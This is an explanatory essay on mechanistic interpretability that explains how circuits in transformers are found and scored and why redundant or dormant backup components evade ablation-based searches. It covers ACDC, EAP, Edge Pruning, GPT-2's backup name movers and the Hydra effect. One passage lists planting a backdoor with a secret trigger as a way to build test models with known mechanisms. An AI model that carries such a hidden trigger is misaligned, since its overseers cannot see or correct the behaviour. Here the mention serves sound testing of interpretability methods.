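# Testing interpretability methods on models with deliberately planted redundancy

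## What is a circuit, and how is one found and checked?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network's parts produce its behaviour. Much of their work concerns language models, and they typically identify a few dozen parts that together produce one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They call such a set of parts a circuit. They first found circuits by hand and later wrote algorithms to search for them.

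The algorithms are hard to check because a network's weights come from training, not from a design that a proposed circuit could be compared with. One way to test them is to build networks whose mechanism is known in advance and see whether the algorithms recover it. Networks with redundancy, in which two or more parts can each do the same job, are an especially hard test because switching off one part may not change the network's output.

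### A transformer as a running total

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers. The components of each layer compute something from the total and add their result back. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the total into logits, one score for each possible next token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is the usual subject of circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

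Since every component adds to the same total, the input of any component is a plain sum of earlier outputs. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component i as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)),

where y_0 is the embedded text. Each term of the sum is an edge, a connection from one component to a later one, and an experimenter can alter a single term while leaving the others alone. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. A circuit is a subgraph of this network: some of the components, some of the edges, and the claim that they produce a given behaviour.

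The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averages 3.56 in the intact model, which ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

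### Switching a component off

Ablation tests what a head contributes by replacing its output with something else and measuring how the logit difference changes. The choice of replacement matters more than one might expect.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a fixed offset, so removing it can damage the model in ways unrelated to names. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over a reference set of sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names, so the replacement kept what is constant (a name belongs here) and lost what varies (which name, and whether one occurred twice). Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other input, such as the same sentence with "Sally" in place of the second "John", so later components receive a value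 that the model actually produces.

Resampling also allows two opposite experiments. Suppose the clean prompt is the Mary-and-John sentence and the corrupted prompt is the Sally version, for which the model finds "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. In noising, researchers run the model on the clean prompt but replace one head's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the original output was necessary. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt but replace the head's output with its output from the clean run. If the model again prefers "Mary", the clean output was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

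*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Its example is a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which fires when it receives both words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head alone does not restore it, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron does, because its clean output already contains the results of the upstream computation. In this example, noising therefore finds both parts of the circuit, while denoising finds only a cross-section, the neuron.

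Both experiments also fail to detect anything the two prompts share. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the order of "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause, the right answer stays the same, and patching can pick out only the parts that track position.

### Three tests for a proposed circuit

Let C be a proposed circuit in a model M. Wang and colleagues wrote F(C) for the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated, and M∖K for the model with a set of components K ablated. They then set three criteria for C.

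Faithfulness means that the circuit alone performs about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| is small.

For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Later work mostly uses a normalised score, (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's on clean prompts and b′ is the full model's on corrupted ones. A score of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means no better than the corrupted run. The score can also fall outside that range. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) applied it to single exam questions and got values such as 2.15 and −1.57, partly because b and b′ can be so close that dividing by their difference gives extreme values.

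A high score can also mislead because a circuit may match the full model while containing only part of what drives the behaviour. This can happen when the circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely.

Completeness asks that the circuit and the model stay alike under further damage:

for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.

Wang and colleagues introduced this condition to deal with redundancy. They imagine a model with two identical, separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough for the right answer. If the proposed circuit is C₁ alone, it is perfectly faithful but omits C₂. Setting K = C₁ ablates the entire proposed circuit, which then fails, while the full model still gets the right answer through C₂. The large gap between the two results reveals the omission. The simplest version of the test is to remove the whole proposed circuit in this way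 and check whether the behaviour disappears.

Running the full test is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. However, a greedy search for bad cases found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the IOI circuit failed the hardest form of the test.

Minimality guards against padding. For every component v in C there should be some set K, drawn from the rest of C, such that

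|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

K is also needed because of redundancy. When C₁ and C₂ are both in the circuit, removing one part of C₁ has no effect unless C₂ has already been removed. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, if a change of 1% of the original logit difference counts as large.

### Searching by algorithm

Finding the IOI circuit took a long series of patching experiments and much judgement. The algorithms that automate the search fall into three families.

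The most direct is greedy removal. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take a component and one edge that feeds it. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
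3. Compare the output with the full model's by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another (0 if they are identical). If the divergence has grown by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge cut. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge, and then to the next component, until none remains.

ACDC measures the effect of cutting one edge from the graph that remains at that step, so the result can depend on the order of the cuts. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges, which is manageable for GPT-2 small but infeasible for a model with millions of edges.

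Gradient methods avoid the separate runs. A gradient records how fast the output would change if one nudged an internal value slightly, and a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all edges at once. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the distance that the value would have to move. If e is an edge's value and L the measure of performance, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge is

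(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores every edge, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are, but its scores are less accurate than direct patching. On one small model, they explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27).

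One cause of error is easy to picture. If performance happens to be flat around the clean value, the gradient there is near zero and the edge scores as unimportant, even though moving all the way to the corrupted value would change a great deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It blends the embedded clean and corrupted prompts in m steps, takes the gradient at each step, and uses the average:

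(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂z_v, with k running from 1 to m.

Here z and z′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, z_u and z′_u are the outputs of the edge's source on the two prompts, and z_v is the input of its target. With m = 5, the paper's usual setting, EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. The gain in faithfulness depends on the task. On subject–verb agreement, EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG did. On IOI, both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching scores passed 0.8.

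All these scores concern one edge at a time, with every other edge intact. Wu and Barez point out that corrupting two edges together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects.

Learned masks treat the choice of edges as a single optimisation problem. The idea goes back to subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, designed to ask whether a language model already contains the machinery for tasks such as tagging parts of speech. They froze the model's weights and multiplied them by masks between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusted the masks to minimise

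average task loss + λ × (expected share of masks that are not zero).

The second term rewards switching off parts of the model, and λ sets how strongly. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits by masking whole components, interpolating each one between its clean and corrupted outputs, and using KL divergence as the loss.

Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, puts the masks on edges instead of components. Each term y_j in a component's input becomes z·y_j + (1 − z)·ỹ_j, where ỹ_j is the corrupted value and z is the mask for that edge. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 sets each mask to 0 or 1. Because training adjusts all the masks together, the search accounts for how edges act in combination. It also needs more memory, since the model must keep every earlier output separately instead of one running total. A run on CodeLlama-13B, with 3.9 million edges, used 32 H100 processors.

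Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on IOI, cutting about 96.6% of the edges each time and using one H100:

| Method | What it measures | Time, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence from the full model, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | effect of cutting one edge from what remains | 18,783 s | not feasible | 0.92 |
| EAP | estimated effect of cutting one edge from the full model | 21 s | 12,260 s | 3.47 |
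| Edge Pruning | joint effect of all the cuts | 2,756 s | 3,042 s | 0.25 |

Picking one of the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance at this size. These figures come from Edge Pruning's own inventors and don't include EAP-IG. Wu and Barez report that EAP-IG was the most effective method tested in a 2025 benchmark.

### Marking the result

If a reference circuit is available, researchers can score a method by comparing the edges it selects with those in the reference circuit. Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the reference circuit, and recall is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method selected.

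A toy model has ten edges, four of them in the key. A method ranks all ten by importance and places the four correct edges first, second, fourth and seventh. If the top five are kept, they include three of the four correct edges and two of the six wrong ones. Precision is then 3/5, recall is 3/4, and the false-positive rate (the share of wrong edges that are kept) is 2/6.

A different cut-off would give different numbers. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. The area under the curve, the ROC-AUC, summarizes it in one number. For a ranked list, this equals the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the key ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. The toy model has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the ranking orders 20 of them correctly, so the AUC is 20/24 ≈ 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

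A method can have a good AUC and still find a poor circuit. The IOI key, as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, has 1,041 edges out of some 32,000, so a false-positive rate of 5% adds about 1,500 wrong edges, more than the key contains.

The AUC also depends on choices that have little to do with the search algorithm. ACDC scored 0.868 on IOI when it replaced activations with corrupted ones and 0.226 when it replaced them with zeros. On another task it scored 0.434 when it minimised KL divergence and 0.972 when it used the logit difference. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods by faithfulness.

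Three hand-analysed circuits became the standard answer keys for scoring circuit-finding algorithms. The first is IOI. The second is greater-than, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year (262 edges). The third is docstring, in which a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation (37 edges). People found all three with much the same patching experiments that the algorithms automate, and Conmy and colleagues warned that the answer keys were not fully reliable. When an algorithm returns an edge that the key lacks, the algorithm may have erred or the human analysts may have missed something, and the score is the same in either case.

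Faithfulness can be measured without knowing the true circuit, and recent comparisons rely on it. The main example is *MIB* (2025), a public benchmark with a leaderboard for circuit discovery. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on MIB that scored entries by the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes. Entrants gained most by combining several methods and by discarding components whose contribution was unstable. But as the example of C₁ and C₂ shows, a circuit with only one of two duplicate paths is fully faithful, so this kind of scoring cannot penalise the omission of the other path, which can be detected only by someone who knows that path exists.

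Researchers can put a known circuit or behaviour into a model in three ways. The first is to write a short program, such as one that reverses a list, and use a tool called Tracr to compile it into the weights of a small transformer, so that the role of every component is known. The second is to train a network under the constraint that chosen components perform chosen steps of the computation. The third is to plant a behaviour in an ordinary model, typically a backdoor, which is a response that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. With a backdoor, the researcher knows what was added and what triggers it, but not always which components produce it.

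## Why can a component that matters look idle?

Ablation relies on the assumption that if a head contributes to the output, removing it should change the output. Philosophers call this the counterfactual theory of causation, and they have long known cases where it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) takes David Lewis's 1973 theory as the standard version. For Lewis, an event e causally depends on an event c if e would occur with c and would not occur without it. When both events have occurred, only the second condition needs to be checked. Noising checks this condition, with a head's clean output as c and the model's right answer as e.

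### Two kinds of spare cause

Suppose that Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. He would still have died if only one of them had poisoned him, so his death does not depend on either dose alone. This is overdetermination, in which both causes act and either is enough. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) uses such cases to argue that the simple "but-for" test recognises too few causes.

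Preemption also involves a spare cause, but only one of the two causes acts. In the Stanford entry's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, doesn't fire. If she had not shot, he would have, so the death doesn't depend on her either, even though she alone caused it.

Lewis dealt with the case of the assassins by looking for a chain of dependences. Once the bullet is in the air, the partner has already held his fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the woman who fired it. No such chain leads from her partner to the death. Lewis set overdetermination aside because he thought people had no clear judgement about what to call the cause.

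Halpern's later definition, which Dyrkolbotn sets out formally, tests possible causes in groups instead. A set of variables is a cause if changing all of them would undo the outcome, with any other variables held at their actual values, and if no smaller set would do the same. Under this definition, the pair of Jane and Julie is a cause.

The verdict can still depend on which alternatives are allowed. Suppose Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob survives only if both women give less, so Jane is part of the cause. If Julie could also have given nothing, changing Julie's dose alone would have saved him, so Jane is no longer part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn considers this a defect in the definition. Anyone who ablates a network faces the same issue, because the alternative can be zero, an average or a value from another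 prompt.

### Mueller's argument

Mueller (2024) argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers had adopted the counterfactual theory along with its blind spots. People seldom encounter overdetermination in daily life, but many neurons in a network layer act at once, and some probably affect a later component in similar ways. Suppose the later component saturates, meaning that its response flattens once its input is high enough. Either of two neurons can then drive it close to its maximum, and the other adds little. Ablating either one changes almost nothing, so a search that tests one component at a time discards both.

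The two neurons can do different jobs. Mueller imagines one that detects geography terms and one that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. They may have nearly the same effect on a narrow set of questions, but more varied prompts would reveal the difference, so he recommends diverse data as well as better interventions.

Mueller had real examples of preemption from the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues had found backup heads that take over when the name movers are ablated. He thought such backups would be easier to find than overdetermined components, since a researcher can remove the components already discovered and see what starts to matter. With overdetermination, there is no discovered component to start from. Testing every combination of components would find them, but there are far too many combinations to test.

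Accepting a few missed components makes the search tractable, but Mueller warns that the omissions may systematically hide some kinds of behaviour, because networks may encode some kinds more redundantly than others. He also points out that circuit methods usually apply a threshold to the effects to get a yes-or-no result. A partial cause, which one might expect to show up as a small effect in a continuous network, can then be excluded.

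That second reply is limited, because a lower threshold would recover a component with a small effect but not one with no effect. It was unclear how often the effect is truly zero. Mueller conceded that when several components support one output, their contributions usually add up, which makes each of them detectable. He also wrote that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He proposed that researchers build shared toy models with overdetermination and preemption, and develop methods on those first.

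### Two heads and three gates

Conmy and colleagues had already built a toy model with overdetermination in an appendix to the ACDC paper. It is a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and a residual stream that holds a single number. Each head always outputs 1, and an MLP computes m(x), where x is the sum of the two outputs. Ablating a head means setting its output to 0.

Everything therefore depends on m. Conmy and colleagues used

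m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With both heads active, x is 2, so 1 − x is −1, the ReLU returns 0 and the output is 1. With one head active, x is 1, the ReLU again returns 0 and the output is still 1. Only when both heads are off does the ReLU return 1 and the output fall to 0. This is an OR gate.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model for two more gates. An AND gate needs both inputs. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, and Chen and colleagues let the second head output 1.5 to tell them apart. The slope in the table is the gradient of m.

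| Gate | m(x) | Both heads on | One head on | Both off | Slope, both on | Slope, both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(For the ADDER gate with both heads off, x = 0 lies exactly on the bend of the ReLU. The table gives the slope on the upper side, towards which the heads would move it.)

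For the OR gate, m is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Attribution patching therefore gives each head a score of (0 − 1) · 0 = 0. This estimate is correct because removing one head changes nothing. A more accurate estimate of single-head effects would therefore not help.

Single ablation can also overstate the combined effect of components. In the AND gate, removing either head lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, but removing both heads together also lowers it by only 1. In the OR gate, the separate effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is again 1. The separate effects add up to the joint effect only in the ADDER gate (1 + 1.5 = 2.5). *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures this mismatch in pre-trained language models by ablating every subset of a chosen group of neurons, which is practical only for small groups (ten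 neurons have 1,024 subsets).

Denoising starts from the opposite state, with both heads off. Switching on either head of the OR gate raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising detects both heads. In the AND gate, switching on one head leaves the output at 0, so it detects neither. The ADDER gate's output changes whenever either head is switched on or off.

### What the search methods recover

Conmy and colleagues ran three methods on the OR gate, and none returned exactly the two heads.

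ACDC found one of the two heads, and which one it found depended on the order of its search. It cut the connection from the first head it tried, and the output didn't change, so it left that connection cut. When it then cut the connection from the other head, the output dropped from 1 to 0, so it restored that connection.

Subnetwork probing also found one head, but it added several nodes that play no part, including a head's key and value inputs, which Conmy and colleagues could not explain. The third method, head importance scoring, ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the top k. Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed it in 2019 for pruning. It found neither head and kept an input node that the gate doesn't use.

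Conmy and colleagues played down this failure. They wrote that many easy fixes exist and that explaining real language models should come first, because it is less clear which improvements would help most with those models. They also noted that gradient scores for edges had since proved very effective on other tasks despite being no better at OR gates. Their point about priorities is fair, but reference circuits found by hand could not have shown how much the weakness matters.

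Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. They ran each method by noising, as its inventors had, and then in a denoising version. They took the three methods to stand for greedy search, linear estimation from gradients, and learned masks, and summarised what each family can recover:

| Intervention | Family | AND inputs | OR inputs | ADDER inputs | Faithful? | Complete? |
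|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | greedy search | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Noising | linear estimation | all | none | all | no | no |
| Noising | learned masks | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Denoising | greedy search | some | all | all | no | yes |
| Denoising | linear estimation | none | all | all | no | no |
| Denoising | learned masks | some | all | all | no | yes |

In the two-head model, "some" means one of the two heads. Switching from noising to denoising swaps the AND and OR columns and leaves the ADDER column unchanged.

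The families give different results because they differ in what else is switched off when they evaluate a connection. EAP scores every connection with all the others intact, so it never tests one OR input with the other removed. ACDC does, because it keeps its earlier cuts. Learned masks reach a similar result by optimisation. If masks z₁ and z₂ scale the two heads, the OR gate's output stays at 1 as long as z₁ + z₂ is at least 1. The penalty on non-zero masks is then lowest when one mask is 1 and the other is 0. According to Chen and colleagues, the masks' starting values determine which head is kept.

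So two runs of one method on the same model can return different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how small differences in the prompts can change which of a model's redundant pathways greedy pruning keeps. The resulting circuits differ in structure but implement the same computation. A researcher who finds different circuits for two sets of prompts might wrongly conclude that the model uses two mechanisms.

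The table covers only three gates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that others may exist, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one input is on. They note that comparing noising with denoising does not capture XOR's logic. They also assume that each gate feeds directly into the model's output. Within those limits, the table supports running both interventions and pooling the results, as Chen and colleagues then did in GPT-2 small.

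### The smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete one

The last two columns of the table follow from a corollary about how few connections a circuit needs. Here Chen and colleagues measure completeness by the simple test of removing the whole circuit. They state that

- the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all inputs of every AND gate, all inputs of every ADDER gate and any one input of each OR gate;
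- the smallest circuit with the best possible completeness contains all inputs of every OR gate, all inputs of every ADDER gate and any one input of each AND gate.

The proof goes through the gates one at a time, each with inputs A₁ and A₂. An OR gate is like the duplicate sub-circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined. A₁ alone is enough for faithfulness, but removing the circuit has its full effect only if the circuit also includes A₂.

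The reverse is true of an AND gate. A circuit with A₁ alone cannot switch the gate on, so faithfulness requires A₂. But cutting A₁ out of the model already disables the gate, so cutting A₂ as well changes nothing more. In an ADDER gate, each input makes its own contribution, so a circuit that leaves one out does worse on both tests.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four sources and three gates:

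B₁ = A₁ AND A₂, B₂ = A₃ OR A₄, C = B₁ + B₂.

C is 2 when all sources are on. The smallest faithful circuit has five of the six connections. It drops the connection from A₃ or the one from A₄, and C stays at 2. The smallest complete circuit also has five connections, but it keeps those from A₃ and A₄ and drops the one from A₁ or the one from A₂.

This explains why noising became the default. A method that rewards faithfulness and small size will discard the redundant half of every OR gate, which is correct by those criteria. Better optimisation would only make it do this more reliably.

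However, the half of the corollary about completeness holds for each gate separately, and only as long as the gate's link to the output stays in place. In the example, the circuit also includes the connections from B₁ and B₂ to C, and cutting those two alone brings C to 0, whatever happens further up. A circuit that omits A₃ would therefore pass the removal test, because the test also cuts A₃'s only route to the output.

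The full completeness test of Wang and colleagues does detect the omission of A₃. If the removed subset K is the connection from A₄ to B₂, the circuit without A₃ falls from 2 to 1, while the full model stays at 2. The full test is also stricter about AND gates because K may be empty. The test then reduces to faithfulness, and a circuit that lacks A₁ fails. Under the full test, all six connections are necessary.

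### A backup that is off in both runs

Denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate because each of them is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one. A dormant backup is off in both. As an illustration, take a model with an input x that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and with two components:

A = x

D = ReLU(x − A)

output = A + D

A copies the input to the output. D compares the input with what A has passed on and supplies whatever is missing. In the intact model nothing is missing, so D is 0 on both prompts. The possible experiments are few enough to list:

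| Experiment | A | D | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Noise D | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Noise A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | falls by 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 1 | rises by 1 |
| Denoise D | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Noising one component at a time finds neither A nor D. When A is set to 0, D becomes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and compensates. Setting D to its corrupted value just replaces 0 with 0. Denoising finds A but not D, because D already has its clean value in the corrupted run. Pooling the results of both interventions, which is the remedy for OR gates, therefore still misses D. D's effect appears only when A is held at 0, where removing D takes the output from 1 to 0.

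Mueller wrote that simple ablation would discover the acting cause in a case of preemption, but not the backup. The table shows that ablation finds the acting cause only if the backup doesn't compensate for it completely. Here D compensates completely for A, so noising A doesn't change the output. If D supplied only 0.7 · ReLU(x − A), noising A would lower the output from 1 to 0.7. A's effect would then be detectable, but only 30% as large as it would be without D.

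Cutting a connection instead of a whole component gives a different result for A. If we replace only what A adds to the output, D still receives A's clean value, so D stays at 0 and the output falls to 0. ACDC cuts connections in this way, so it would keep A and discard D. The experiment corresponds to Lewis's bullet in mid-air, where the intervention comes after the backup has already "held its fire". Halpern's definition gives the same result by holding D at its actual value.

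On both accounts, A caused the output and D did not, which is correct as an explanation of this particular output. But a complete circuit includes everything that can support the behaviour, and that includes D. Whoever writes the answer key for a model with a dormant backup has to decide whether to list only the components that caused the output or all those that can support the behaviour.

Gradient-based scores don't reveal D either. EAP gives it a score of 0 because its clean and corrupted values are the same. The averaging in EAP-IG can help with an OR gate. Suppose the gate's two heads each output the value of x instead of a constant 1. Over five steps from the corrupted to the clean input, their outputs add up to 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope of m is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. Each head then gets a score of magnitude 0.4, while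 EAP gives it 0. EAP-IG still gives the dormant backup, D, a score of 0 because its clean and corrupted values don't differ.

Mueller suggested a broader kind of denoising, where the researcher sets an inactive component to a high value, even if the component doesn't take that value on either prompt. Setting D to 1 in the corrupted run raises the output to 1. But any component that can push the output in the right direction would pass this test, including one that the model never switches on for this task. A positive result shows that D could support the behaviour if something activated it, but doesn't show that removing A would activate it.

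To establish that, one has to remove A and then test D. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this idea to the IOI circuit. It ranked the eight documented backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation. However, the method starts from a known set of primary heads. In the two-component model, noising alone would not have identified which component to remove first.

A planted OR gate and a planted dormant backup are therefore different tests. Denoising is enough to solve the OR gate, but a method that solves it may still give a dormant backup a score of exactly zero.

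## What redundancy do ordinary language models contain?

A perfectly dormant backup is easy to specify, but planting one is useful only if trained models contain something similar. The best-documented candidate is in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads while checking whether they had missed any components.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

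Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that write the answer directly. They used path patching, a form of noising that corrupts only what a head sends along chosen paths, here the direct path to the logits. Corrupting head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference (the layer comes first, then the head, both counted from zero). To check that these heads copy names in general, they computed what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they limit the loss when the model makes confident mistakes.

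They then removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching in the damaged model, other heads were now writing the name. They labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers", so the number eight is partly their choice. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

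*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three primary heads lowered the margin between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the primaries and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. The backups' combined direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the primaries were removed. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

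As a group, the backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, so they aren't strictly dormant. A search that examines only the intact model therefore has a signal to detect, although it is much smaller than the backups' importance after the primaries fail.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads. Its performance came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so including those heads did not improve faithfulness. The smaller circuit's weakness showed only under further ablation, which broke the circuit but not the full model.

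Wang and colleagues suspected that training produces spare heads because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages robustness. They also noted that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant modules, but that parts with different jobs can look redundant on a narrow set of prompts. Later evidence fits the second idea. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ran GPT-2 small on more general text and found that the backup heads moved names there too, with the primary heads intact, so they are "backups" only relative to the IOI sentences.

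### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested the dropout explanation on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They applied resample ablation to one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays.

For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also break whatever depends on the layer.

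When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 partly compensated. Its direct effect on the output grew, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect to occur.

The other part involved no takeover. Some late MLPs lower the logit of the top prediction, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was gone. McGrath and colleagues called this erasure and illustrated the difference with the equation

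y = x + f.

If f = −x, then y is 0 whatever x is, so ablating x leaves y unchanged because there was no net contribution to restore. If f is a dormant backup for x, ablating x also leaves y unchanged, but because f replaces x's contribution. An experimenter who records only y cannot tell the two cases apart.

At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the erasing MLPs, so the 92% figure is not evidence of spare attention heads. Takeover by attention mattered more in earlier layers. The experiments removed whole layers on a single kind of prompt, so they could not identify which heads took over.

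### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda asked whether the same thing happens to individual heads on ordinary text. They studied several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on text from The Pile, a large general training set, with a million tokens for most models. They applied resample ablation to one head at a time, using unrelated text, and defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

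where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head.

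Rushing and Nanda split the total into changes in later heads, changes in later MLPs, and a third source that they had not expected. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. A head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and the new factor S′ is smaller. Everything that remains then counts for more. When only this rescaling follows the head,

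Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. This is less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

The last attention layer of Pythia-160M allows a clean test because attention and MLP run in parallel there and only the normalisation comes afterwards. On the tokens where one head in this layer mattered most, S was larger than S′ 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit although the head had been supporting that token.

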